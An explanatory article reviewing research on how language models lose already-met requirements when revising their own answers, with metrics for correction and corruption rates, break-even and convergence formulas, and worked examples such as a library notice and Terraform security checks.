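# How self-revision makes language models lose requirements they had already met, and how protection sets try to prevent it

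## How a language model criticises and revises its own answer

In self-refinement, a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes an answer, criticises it and then rewrites it to fix the faults. The rewrite often fixes something, but it can also break something the first answer got right, such as a word limit, a required heading or a rule from the instructions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextGuard*, call this loss a revision regression. They try to prevent it with a protection set, a list of confirmed content that the model is instructed not to change.

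### Revising usually means writing again

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. It chooses each token based on the preceding text, including what it has already written. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text the model can reference while generating a response, including the response itself. As a conversation continues, the developer's standing instructions, every user message and every earlier answer stay in the window.

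A model revising its answer may not use the instructions even when they are in its context window. Windows are now large, and Claude Fable 5.2's million tokens leave ample room for the instructions when it revises a one-page notice. But Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect it calls context rot.

The model revises its draft by writing a whole new answer, with the request, the draft and the criticism in its context window. It doesn't edit the draft in place, so a sentence from the draft appears in the new answer only if the model writes it again.

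*To Diff or Not to Diff?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes rewriting the entire code as the predominant practice in programming, even for minor edits, and says this raises the risk of unintended changes. The paper explains the practice by noting that models train on complete, well-formed code. A whole program resembles that code much more than a patch does, since a patch is a list of fragments with directions for where to put them. The researchers trained a small coding model on several output formats. It solved 57% of editing tasks on average when it wrote the whole program, and 14% when it wrote the barest kind of patch, which locates changes by line number. Patches built around whole functions did about as well as full rewriting, so the difficulty seems to lie in the format rather than in local editing itself.

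Developers can also train a model to favour either targeted edits or rewrites. According to OpenAI's *Introducing canvas*, the company trained its model for canvas, an editing window added to ChatGPT in 2024, to make targeted edits when the user selects a passage and to favour rewrites otherwise.

The main exception is the agent, a model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line or a file editor. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* describes how Claude sends an exact string from a file together with its replacement. The developer's software then replaces the string and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. If the string occurs nowhere in the file, or in several places, the software should return an error. An answer in a chat usually has no file behind it, and the model writes the whole answer again.

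### The loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the procedure its standard form. One model does all the work, with no extra training, under three different prompts:

1. The model receives the task and writes a draft.
2. The same model receives the task and the draft, and writes feedback. The prompt asks for feedback that is specific (it points at phrases in the draft) and actionable (it names a change that would help).
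3. If a stopping rule applies, the loop ends and the latest draft is the answer.
4. Otherwise the model receives the task, the draft and the feedback, writes a new version, and the loop goes back to step 2.

In one example, a language model drafts a short program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The model then criticises the program as slow, recommends the formula N(N+1)/2, and rewrites the program to use it.

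In symbols, a single revision is

y(t+1) ~ M( · | x, y(t), f(t) )

where x is the task, y(t) is the draft after t revisions, f(t) is the feedback on that draft and M is the model. The tilde means that the new draft is a draw from the range of answers the model might give, so the same inputs can lead to different revisions. In practice Madaan and colleagues also put all the earlier drafts and feedback into the prompt, in the hope that the model would avoid repeating mistakes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, use nearly the same formula, with a separate term for this history.

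The draft y(t) appears in the formula only to the right of the bar, as input to the model, so the formula doesn't require y(t+1) to resemble it. Any resemblance comes from the model's tendency to copy and from instructions in the prompt about what to keep.

Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, for at most four rounds, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. The gains varied widely between tasks. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15 to 45. On school mathematics it rose only from 92.9 to 93.1, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics answers was that everything looked good. Most of the benefit also came early. On the sentence-writing task, the average score across the three models was 29.0 for the first draft and 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 after successive revisions.

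These are old models, and for several of the tasks the score was how often a person or GPT-4 preferred the refined output. Such a score can easily hide a lost requirement, because the rewrite may be better overall and still break a rule. Madaan and colleagues noticed a similar problem in acronym generation, where one aspect of the output could improve from one round to the next while another declined, so they had the model score each aspect separately and used the scores to select an output.

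The stopping rule also causes problems. The loop can end after a fixed number of rounds or when the model judges the draft good enough. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that under the second rule the critic frequently accepts the first draft, so on most questions the loop ends after one round of feedback with no revision. The paper also describes a stricter critic, which must withhold approval until the model has written at least two refined drafts. Forcing revisions makes hidden faults more likely to be found, but it presumably also means rewriting many drafts that had no faults.

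### Who supplies the criticism

The feedback f(t) can come from the model, a person ("you forgot the date"), or a verifier. A verifier is a program or fixed rule outside the model, such as a word counter or a suite of software tests.

In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that roughly 10% of about 159,000 queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, requested some form of refinement. Some of these users specified what was wrong, and others just wanted a better version. To compare the two situations, Lee and colleagues gave models 1,000 hard problems, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and let them revise their answers over five turns. When the commercial reasoning models had to find their own faults, their scores changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. When models were told in the next message which checklist items they had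 failed, most of the larger ones ended above 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 gained almost 80 points to reach 98.4%.

The second result is somewhat inflated because the feedback came from the same checklist used to score the answers, and few real users give such thorough feedback. Still, the contrast is large enough to suggest that finding the fault was the hard part for models in 2025.

Researchers seem to have drawn the same lesson. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that almost every new refinement system among them bases its criticism on an outside signal, such as the result of running the code or a search for supporting documents. Papers in which a model corrects itself without one have become rare.

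People now routinely have language models revise their own answers repeatedly. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) lists scientific writing, coding, summarisation and agent systems as areas where people feed a model's revised text back to it for further revision. In code repair, software runs the program and returns the error messages to the model, which then tries again. Agents do much the same with what they observe after acting.

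Self-revision is also used to make training data. In *R2-Write* (2026), a writer model drafts an answer, a judge model comments on it and scores it against a list of criteria, and the writer revises it until the exchange can serve as a worked example of reflection and revision for training other models. If a revision raises the score but drops a requirement that the criteria don't cover, the example also trains those models to drop such requirements.

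### Kinds of requirement

A constraint, or requirement, is a condition that the answer must meet. Researchers divide constraints up in different ways, but most of what users and developers ask for falls under one of these headings:

- Format: a recipe must give its ingredients as a bulleted list.
- Required or forbidden words: a product description must include the model number, or must not include the word "cheap".
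- Length: an essay must run to between 450 and 500 words.
- Procedure: a customer-service agent must confirm who the customer is before it issues a refund.
- Conditional rule: if the user mentions a medical emergency, the answer must open with the emergency number.
- Persona or tone: the answer must sound like a patient schoolteacher.

*AGENTIF* (2025), a test of instruction-following in agents, points out that whether a conditional rule applies can depend on the model's own output, as with a rule about table layout that applies only if the answer has a table. A revision that adds a table must therefore follow a rule that didn't apply to the draft.

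The more important division is between constraints that a program can check and those that need a judge, meaning a person or another model that reads the answer and gives a verdict. *RECAST* (2025), a method for producing training data with many constraints, divides its 19 constraint types this way. Short programs check length, format and the presence of a word, while a model judges tone and persona. Procedures and conditional rules can require either kind of check. For example, a program can use a log to check whether the identity check came before the refund, but a judge has to decide whether what the user described was an emergency.

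Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built IFEval, a widely used test made up entirely of checkable constraints. It has 25 types of constraint and leaves out instructions like "write with a funny tone" because the standard is unclear. Some cases were still borderline. If an email must end with a given sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, a plain text comparison fails it, because the formatting marks are part of the text. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser check that strips out formatting and can ignore the first or last line. This check can wrongly pass an answer, since one that is too long may fit its word limit once the first line is removed.

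Outside such tests, programs check only a small share of what people ask for. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks that each came with 25 to 35 working rules like those in real software projects. Deterministic checks alone decided 13% of the verdicts, and a model judge helped decide the rest.

A language model judging an answer can pass requirements that the answer doesn't meet. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of rule-based checks on prompts that combined several checkable instructions. With five instructions, 57% of answers met all of them according to the rule-based checks, but 82% did according to GPT-4o. With more instructions, the gap widened to 21% against 66%. GPT-4o is well behind current models, and a newer judge would probably do better. But a judge that passes unmet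 requirements will also tend to miss the ones that a revision has just broken.

### A worked example: the library notice

Suppose a town library asks a model for a short notice about a one-day closure on 9 March and sets five requirements. The model's 94-word draft meets four of them but doesn't give the date. The model criticises its draft and correctly reports that readers can't tell when the library will be shut. Its revised notice opens with the date, adds a sentence apologising for the inconvenience, and is 108 words long.

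| Requirement | Kind | Who can check it | Draft | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 100 words | Length | Program | Met (94) | Not met (108) |
| Gives the date, "9 March" | Required words | Program | Not met | Met |
| Avoids the word "unfortunately" | Forbidden word | Program | Met | Met |
| Lists the branches that stay open as bullet points | Format | Program | Met | Met |
| Sounds like a friendly librarian | Persona | Judge | Met | Met |

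The date is a repair, a requirement that the draft failed and the rewrite meets. The word limit is a regression, a requirement that the draft met and the rewrite fails. Counting regressions properly takes more care than this table suggests. The notice met four of the five requirements before the revision and still meets only four, so the library can't put it on the door. The criticism was accurate, and adding "on 9 March" to the first sentence would have met all five requirements, with the whole draft at 97 words.

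## What counts as losing a constraint

The rewritten library notice gained its date and lost its word limit. To count changes like these, someone has to check every constraint twice, once on the draft and once on the rewrite, and keep the two verdicts together. Each constraint then has one of four outcomes:

| | Met in the rewrite | Not met in the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Met in the draft | Kept | Regression |
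| Not met in the draft | Repair | Still unmet |

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, turns the four counts into two rates. Applied to constraints, the correction rate c is the share of unmet constraints that a revision repairs, and the corruption rate γ (gamma) is the share of met constraints that it breaks:

c = repairs / (repairs + still unmet)

γ = regressions / (regressions + kept)

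The library's rewrite repairs the one constraint the draft had missed but loses one of the four it had met, so the correction rate c is 100% and γ is 25%. The correction rate is undefined for a draft that meets every constraint, because there is nothing to repair.

Both checks have to apply the same rule to the same tasks. If the library counts the title towards the word limit in the rewrite but not in the draft, it may report a regression when only the rule has changed.

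Reitich counts whole answers as right or wrong, which can hide losses when an answer has many constraints. Jiang and colleagues write all-or-nothing scoring as a product, with a 1 for each met constraint and a 0 for each unmet one, so a single 0 makes the whole answer a failure. Under this scoring, a revision can count as a regression only if the draft met every constraint. The library's notice failed both before and after the revision, so it is counted as "still unmet", and the count doesn't show that the revision broke the word limit.

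Many answers meet some constraints but not others, and a pass/fail score for the whole task can miss the loss of a constraint in such an answer. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations with one to three constraints checked by a program. On average, the models passed 25.1% of the tasks but met 37.5% of the individual constraints.

### What a net score hides

Reitich's clearest example uses two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, and 500 arithmetic problems. Each model answered the problems alone, then again with the other model's worked solution in its prompt. Although this isn't self-refinement, the results are counted the same way.

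| | Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solutions | Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 305 | 163 |
| Right before, wrong after | 114 | 10 |
| Wrong before, right after | 32 | 263 |
| Wrong before and after | 49 | 64 |
| Accuracy before | 83.8% | 34.6% |
| Accuracy after | 67.4% | 85.2% |
| Correction rate c | 39.5% | 80.4% |
| Corruption rate γ | 27.2% | 5.8% |

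The extra step fixed 32 of Llama 3.2's answers and broke 114, for a net loss of 82. The net total doesn't show the 32 fixes, which are a reason the step might be worth keeping for problems that Llama 3.2 is likely to get wrong. If it had fixed none, the sensible choice would be to drop it. Mistral's net gain of 253 likewise doesn't show the 10 problems it got wrong after solving them alone.

The two rates account for the net change exactly. If p₀ is the share of answers right before the step and p₁ the share right after it, then

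p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

The first term is the gain from corrections and the second is the loss from corruptions. Because both terms depend on p₀, revision with the same c and γ can improve weak drafts and worsen strong ones.

Published results often give only total scores. Reitich gives the example of a 2024 experiment by Jie Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 could have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of them, which means its correction rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. It broke between eight and seventeen right answers, depending on how many wrong ones it fixed.

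A model's corruption rate also depends on how the revision is set up. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, but broke 100 when the prompt also included material that Mistral had written to help. Reports of a corruption rate should therefore describe the revision step, including what was in the prompt.

Papers also divide the number of lost answers by different totals. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) defines regression as a share of all questions, not just those the model had answered correctly. Mistral's 10 lost answers come to 2.0% by that definition and 5.8% by Reitich's γ. Bilal and colleagues also have the model refine several attempts at each problem and take a vote. They measure regression on the winning answer, so an attempt that goes from right to wrong doesn't count if the others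 outvote it.

### Never met, met on and off, or no longer wanted

If the final answer fails to meet a constraint, either an earlier draft met it and a revision lost it, which is a regression, or no draft ever met it. Scoring only the final answer doesn't distinguish these cases, and they need different remedies. Telling a model to leave the parts that already work unchanged may prevent a regression, but it can't fix a constraint that the draft never met.

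A constraint can also oscillate, meaning the model loses it, regains it and loses it again. *Repairing Language Model Pipelines by Meta Self-Refining Competing Constraints at Runtime* (Eshghie, 2025) describes loops in which satisfying one constraint violates another. The library could easily cause one by asking for a short notice with full directions to every open branch. The model adds the directions and breaks the word limit, then cuts the text and loses the directions. A count of losses has to cover every round, because comparing the first draft with the last may show no change. Eshghie's remedy is to watch the history for such loops and have another model write an instruction that balances the competing demands.

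Oscillation is also different from getting stuck. Jiang and colleagues gave models up to eight revisions, with a program reporting every remaining fault. Depending on the type of constraint, 8% to 14% of the failed runs ended in a repeating cycle of two to four drafts. Far more, 49% to 71%, ended with the same text three times in a row, so the faults in that text remained.

A model has not lost a requirement if the user has withdrawn it. If the library says in its next message that the notice can be any length, a 108-word notice breaks no requirement. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 50-turn conversations where a new constraint sometimes replaces an old one, and scores each response only on the constraints active at that turn. Scoring against the original list would penalise a model for doing as the user asked.

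A requirement can stop applying even though nobody withdrew it. If a revision deletes a table, for example, a rule about the table's layout no longer applies, which counts as a loss only if someone wanted the table.

### Regressions in infrastructure code

Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, give one of the larger counts of regressions over repeated repairs. They studied infrastructure as code, which consists of text files that describe cloud resources such as storage, networks and access permissions. A tool called Terraform reads the files and creates the resources. Another, Checkov, tests the files against security rules, such as requiring stored data to be encrypted.

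In each run, a model wrote Terraform code from a plain-language request. Programs checked the code against syntax and security rules, and the model received a summary of the errors and wrote a new version, up to five times. The summary didn't list the checks the code already passed. Agyekum and Santos used 458 requests, several prompt styles and two 2024-generation models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large. They collected 5,968 timelines, each a series of versions of one piece of code. They tracked 30 checks across the 4,440 transitions in these timelines, where a transition is a pair of consecutive versions that both had security results.

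They counted regressions in two ways, with very different results:

| | Inclusive count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions with a regression | 1,103 (24.8%) | 231 (5.2%) |
| Timelines with a regression | 823 (13.8%) | 194 (3.3%) |
| Individual regressions | 2,639 | 282 |

The timeline percentages are low partly because many timelines had no transitions, so no regression could appear in them. There were 4,440 transitions across 5,968 timelines, which means at least 1,528 timelines had none. The transition figures better show how often a repair breaks something.

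The gap between the two counts arises because one check can apply to several resources. Agyekum and Santos give the example of two storage buckets that both pass the encryption check. The model restructures the code, and now one bucket passes and the other fails. The inclusive count records a regression, because the check passed before and now fails somewhere. The strict count requires a check to pass everywhere before and fail everywhere after, so it records nothing. Applying the two definitions to some other cases shows where each goes wrong:

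| Encryption check before | Encryption check after | Inclusive count | Strict count | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both buckets pass | One passes, one fails | Regression | None | One bucket lost encryption |
| Both buckets pass | Both fail | Regression | Regression | Both lost encryption |
| One passes, one fails | The same | Regression | None | Nothing changed |
| One passes, one fails | Both fail | Regression | None | One bucket lost encryption |
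| Both buckets pass | The code no longer has any buckets | None | None | The revision deleted the buckets |

Agyekum and Santos call most of the inclusive regressions measurement artifacts and treat the strict figure as their main result. "Artifact" is the right word for the third row, where the inclusive rule counts a loss that didn't occur, but not for their own example, because a company with one newly unencrypted bucket has a real problem. They concede that strict counting can miss partial losses, and they advise people who run such systems to act on the inclusive count. There are 872 transitions that count as regressions only under the inclusive rule, and we can't tell how many were real losses without a record for each resource.

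They also call the inclusive rate an upper bound, which seems too strong. As the last row shows, neither count includes a security setting that disappears along with its resource. Neither includes a repair that leaves the code too broken to scan, because there are no results after the repair to compare with the earlier ones.

The choice of count can change a conclusion. In the runs where the prompt included retrieved security documentation, 38% of Mistral's timelines had a regression under the inclusive count, against 3% of Gemini's. Under the strict count, neither model had any. It's hard to believe that Mistral never broke anything in 929 timelines, so the strict count probably misses real regressions in code with many resources.

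Agyekum and Santos then sorted the 1,103 inclusive transitions by cause. They attributed 79.0% to restructuring, in which the model added, removed or renamed blocks of code while fixing something else. Small changes to otherwise similar code accounted for 15.5%, and deletion of a security setting for 3.6%. A program did the sorting, and nobody checked its results against human judgement. The program tested for restructuring first, so it counted a rewrite that both moved blocks and deleted a setting as restructuring. Agyekum and Santos don't report how often harmless repairs restructured the code, which makes the 79.0% hard to interpret.

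Transitions with a regression changed 140 lines on average, about 2.6 times as many as the 54 lines changed in the others. This doesn't prove that large edits cause the losses, because some faults may both need larger edits and be harder to fix correctly.

In 36.6% of the 2,639 regressions in the inclusive count, the check passed again later in the same timeline, usually after the next repair. Agyekum and Santos also report checks that flipped back and forth in 1,698 timelines, but regressions in only 823. These figures are hard to reconcile, since a check can't flip back and forth without going from pass to fail at least once. Agyekum and Santos don't explain the difference, so the 1,698 figure is best left aside.

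The study ran each setup once and acknowledges that newer models may preserve passing checks more reliably. It is good evidence that repairs break checks that were passing, but much weaker evidence of how often a current model would do this.

### Reporting the best version so far

According to Agyekum and Santos, earlier studies of this kind of code repair all reported the best result up to each round. Suppose a draft meets four of five constraints, the first revision meets all five and the second meets three. The best-so-far scores are 4, 5 and 5. These scores can never fall, even when a revision meets fewer constraints than the one before, but a user who takes the latest version gets one that meets only three.

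Best-so-far scores are fair when the system keeps every version and returns the best one, which requires a check good enough to recognise it. Jiang and colleagues had such a check, and they ended each run at the first draft that met every constraint. Their success curves can't fall either, and they don't show what another revision would have done to a finished answer. In ordinary self-refinement, the model may well make that revision.

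In the infrastructure study, the best-so-far pass rate rose from 73% to 83%. The average pass rate of the actual versions rose from 73.2% for the first draft to 83.1% after the third repair and 83.4% after the fourth, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth. Agyekum and Santos attribute the drop to regression, which best-so-far reporting hides, and recommend stopping after three repairs. But timelines ended once their code passed everything, so the fifth average covers 1,029 timelines, compared with 1,393 for the fourth. The remaining timelines were presumably harder, which could lower the average even without regression.

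The paired counts are stronger evidence. Between the first and second repairs, the average pass rate rose by seven points, the largest gain of any round, yet 26.6% of the transitions in that step contained a regression under the inclusive count. The average can therefore rise while individual checks fail, even when it is calculated from the actual versions.

### False regressions from a noisy judge

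Checkov applies fixed rules, so it returns the same result each time it checks the same file. But a model that judges tone or persona can accept a text in one run and reject it in the next, as *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) points out. If a model judge passes the friendly tone of the library's draft and then fails the same tone in the rewrite, the tally will include a regression that didn't happen.

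In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two older OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and choosing between two good answers is probably less stable than deciding whether one answer meets a stated requirement. Other judges look more consistent. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), 16 judges had an average test-retest reliability of 0.943 on one set of questions and 0.911 on a harder set, where 1 is perfect.

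Even modest error rates can distort the paired counts. Canaverde and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-oss-120B, on answers that other models had written either to follow a constraint or to break it. It wrongly failed 11.5% of the answers that followed the constraint and wrongly passed 0.7% of those that broke it. Suppose 1,000 constraints hold both before and after a revision, and the judge's errors on the two versions are independent. The judge passes about 885 in the draft, then fails about 102 of those in the rewrite, so they look like regressions. It fails the other 115 in the draft, then passes about 102 of those in the rewrite, so they look like repairs. The net score correctly shows no change, but γ appears to be 11.5% and c nearly 90%, even though the revision broke nothing and nothing needed repair.

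Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A judge that misreads a constraint may misread it in both versions, in which case no false regression appears. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that even different judges tend to make the same mistakes. So 102 false regressions is probably too high an estimate, though the true number could still be large compared with the number of real ones. A lenient judge causes the opposite problem by missing real losses.

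Correcting the average pass rate for the judge's errors doesn't correct the regression count, which depends on which individual verdicts were wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that recovers the true pass rate from the measured one, using the judge's error rates on a sample that people have also labelled. With a judge like GPT-oss-120B, a true pass rate of 95% would be measured as about 84%.

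A more direct safeguard is to judge some unchanged drafts twice. Any "regressions" between the two runs are noise, and their number gives a baseline for comparison with the number found after a real revision. Rao and Callison-Burch similarly sent a tenth of their material to the judges again. A majority vote over repeated verdicts also helps, but Yagubyan needed 11 votes on average to match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time. The judge must stay the same throughout, because Xu and colleagues found that switching judges moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points. They recommend checking format constraints with programs, which keeps judge noise out of at least part of the count.

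## When repairs are worth their losses

A revision helps when it repairs more requirements than it breaks. This depends on how many requirements the draft already meets, as well as on c, the share of unmet requirements the revision repairs, and γ, the share of met requirements it breaks. If a draft meets 75 of 100 requirements, a revision repairs 25 × c and breaks 75 × γ, so it produces a net gain only if c is more than three times γ. If the draft meets 95, the revision repairs 5 × c and breaks 95 × γ, so c must be more than 19 times γ.

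### The break-even condition

With p as the share of requirements that a draft meets, the net change (1 − p)c − pγ is positive when

c > γp / (1 − p)

Reitich derived this condition, and Liu and Meng (2026) derived it independently in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*. Because c can't exceed 100%, every value of p above one half has a corruption rate above which repairs can't make up for the losses. At p = 95%, that rate is 1/19, or about 5.3%, so a revision with a higher corruption rate would do more harm than good even if it repaired every fault in the draft.

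| Share met before, p | c must exceed | c needed if γ is 2% | c needed if γ is 5% | Highest γ that repairs can offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | γ | 2% | 5% | 100% |
| 75% | 3γ | 6% | 15% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 9γ | 18% | 45% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 19γ | 38% | 95% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99γ | Impossible | Impossible | 1.0% |

In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under complex constraints, even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected only 65.4% of its errors after detailed feedback. OpenAI's o3 corrected 18.6%. At those rates, revising a draft that met 95% of its requirements would do net harm if Opus 4.6 broke more than 3.4% of the met requirements, or if o3 broke more than 1.0%.

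The margin may be even narrower, because the faults left in a good draft could be harder to fix. Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist self-correction, while weaker models make shallow ones that are easy to fix. If so, c falls as p rises, and the table overstates the margin for good drafts.

Liu and Meng tested self-correction on two sets of mathematics problems and one of general reasoning questions. Only three models avoided losing accuracy: o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. The others, including GPT-5, got worse. A corruption rate of about 0.5% separated the three from the rest. That boundary probably reflects how well the models already did on these tests. If a model is right 95% of the time and corrupts 0.5% of its correct answers, it must fix more than 9.5% of its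 wrong answers to gain accuracy, but a model that is right half the time needs to fix only just over 0.5%.

The condition also gives the highest starting score at which a revision still helps. Solving it for p gives

p < c / (c + γ)

*AMTFV* (2026), a method that has models verify mathematics answers with tools, corrected 18.4% of wrong answers and broke 2.8% of right ones. At those rates, it should improve any model that is right less than 87% of the time. In the same comparison, ProgCo corrected 9.4% and broke 3.7%, so its limit is about 72%. Matching AMTFV's 2.8% would have raised ProgCo's limit to 77%, even though the two methods' break rates differ by only 0.9 percentage points, compared with 9 points for their correction rates.

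### Revising again and again

After one revision the share of met requirements has changed, and the next revision starts from the new share. If the two rates stay the same,

p(t+1) = p(t)(1 − γ) + (1 − p(t))c

where p(t) is the share met after t rounds. The first term is what survives the revision and the second is what the revision repairs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this recurrence for whole answers, calling 1 − γ the confidence level and c the critique score.

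The share stops changing when repairs and regressions are equal. Setting p(t+1) equal to p(t) gives the limit

p* = c / (c + γ)

which is also the break-even score. Subtracting p* from both sides of the recurrence shows how quickly the share approaches it:

p(t+1) − p* = (1 − c − γ)(p(t) − p*)

Each round multiplies the remaining distance to p* by 1 − c − γ. If c + γ is less than 1, drafts that start below p* improve towards it and drafts that start above p* get worse. At p*, the model may still be changing the text, repairing as many requirements as it breaks in each round.

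Any constant γ above zero therefore keeps the limit below 100%. If γ is zero, the limit is 100% for any c above zero. Reitich points to a case where an outside check made γ zero. In the experiment where GPT-4 reviewed its own mathematics answers, the researchers also tried having it revise only the answers they knew to be wrong. GPT-4 then couldn't break a right answer, and its score rose from 191 to 195.

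Yang and colleagues tested the recurrence on combinations of eight models and eight benchmarks, including IFEval. They estimated c and γ from one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the measured curves followed the predictions closely. They also gave Llama 3 8B sets of starting answers that ranged from 0% to 100% correct in steps of 20 percentage points. Its accuracy settled at the same level each time, as the recurrence predicts. When they added "Are you sure?" to the prompt on school mathematics, the model abandoned more of its right answers, the limit fell below its starting accuracy, and the score declined each round.

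Their claim that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning self-correction without outside feedback, goes too far. Most of the models were small, all of them are now old, and the standard prompt repeated the question instead of requesting criticism. The formula establishes that a limit exists when the rates are constant, but that limit depends on the model and the prompt. Liu and Meng changed it with a prompt that put verification first, which cut GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A single round at a 2% corruption rate can lose at most two points, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds.

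### Whether the rates stay constant

Yang and colleagues checked this assumption by measuring both rates in successive rounds, and found them nearly constant. They show the result for one model, Llama 3 8B. Liu and Meng treat self-correction as a two-state Markov model, in which an answer moves between correct and incorrect with set probabilities. The version of their paper titled *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* defines a separate pair of rates for each round. A developer can therefore apply the break-even condition to the current round even if the rates drift, but predicting the limit from one round requires constant rates.

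There is good reason to expect c to drift down from round to round, even if the model stays equally good at repairing each kind of fault, because fewer easy faults remain. Suppose a draft has 100 unmet requirements, and in each round the model repairs 60% of the easy half and none of the hard half. The first round repairs 30, so c is 30%. Of the 70 left, 20 are easy, and the second round repairs 12 of them, so c drops to 17%. In the third round it is 8%.

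*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* found similar evidence in programming. When GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired their own programs, recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task, so after a few rounds most of the remaining failures should be on tasks the model can't fix. The runs in which Jiang and colleagues' models kept returning the same faulty text are an extreme case, because c had fallen to zero.

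Rates measured on one mixture of tasks can also be wrong for another. Reitich had a model choose between two candidate answers to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Overall accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.0%, but on problems of six or more sentences it fell from 53.7% to 51.5%, because c was only 4.0% and γ was 7.5%. These problems had the lowest starting accuracy and were the only group whose accuracy fell. A low starting score makes a revision more likely to help only if the rates are the same, and they may well be worse on hard problems. Reitich picked this grouping after looking at six, so the example is more of a warning than a finding about long problems.

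The recurrence also assumes that earlier rounds affect the next one only through which requirements are currently met. Yang and colleagues and Liu and Meng both nearly satisfied this assumption by showing the model only the question and its previous answer. Madaan and colleagues' version of the loop violates it because the prompt includes all the earlier drafts and feedback. Even without that history, two correct answers may differ in ways that affect the next revision, for example if one has sound working and the other is right by luck.

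Reitich tested this on a chain of two steps. Mistral answered a problem again after seeing Llama 3.2's solution, and then Qwen 2.5 checked the answer and replaced it if it looked wrong. Reitich measured the rates for each step on two sets of problems, combined them, and predicted the final accuracy on another set. The predictions were within seven points for four of the six kinds of problem, but off by about 11 points for the most deeply nested arithmetic and 12 for pairs of linear equations. Using separate rates for each kind of problem cut the largest error to about six points. So most of the error came from pooling different kinds of problem, and a developer forecasting several rounds should measure the rates separately for each kind.

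### Working through ContextGuard's rates

Jin and colleagues publish enough figures for ContextGuard to apply the formulas to individual requirements. They tested it on CL-Bench, whose 1,899 tasks require a model to apply rules and facts from a long text supplied with the task. Across 31,607 requirements they report a c of 34.3%, a γ of 9.3% and a net gain of 1.86 percentage points. They don't give the starting share in the same place, but the other three figures determine it:

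0.0186 = 0.343(1 − p) − 0.093p

p = (0.343 − 0.0186) / 0.436 ≈ 0.744

The drafts met about 74.4% of the requirements, and the final answers met 76.3%. These figures also imply that 15.7% of the requirements changed status, which matches the change rate in the paper. That is roughly 2,780 repairs and 2,190 regressions. ContextGuard was designed to prevent regressions, but they still cancelled out almost four fifths of the repairs.

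Jin and colleagues revised each answer only once and did not make the projection below. The projection puts their two rates into the recurrence, then repeats the calculation with γ halved.

| | γ = 9.3%, as measured | γ = 4.65%, half as large |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| After 1 round | 76.3% | 79.7% |
| After 2 rounds | 77.3% | 83.0% |
| After 3 rounds | 77.9% | 85.0% |
| After 5 rounds | 78.4% | 86.9% |
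| Limit | 78.7% | 88.1% |

At the measured rates, one round of revision brings the score nearly halfway to its limit, and all later rounds together would add about 2.4 points. Halving γ would add more than that in the first round alone.

Doubling c would raise the limit to the same 88.1%, because the limit depends only on the ratio between the two rates. It would also get there faster, reaching 85.0% after one round. But the model would have to repair 68.6% of unmet requirements, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 managed in CCTU with detailed feedback. For a small model like Qwen3.5-4B, the one in this experiment, preventing losses may be easier.

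The projection is rough for reasons besides drifting rates. The comparison is between an ordinary draft and ContextGuard's final answer, but ContextGuard writes a new draft in between, with a reminder of the instructions, so some of the 9.3% may come from redrafting instead of revision. A model also judged whether requirements were met, so some of the apparent losses and repairs are probably noise.

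### When one loss fails the whole task

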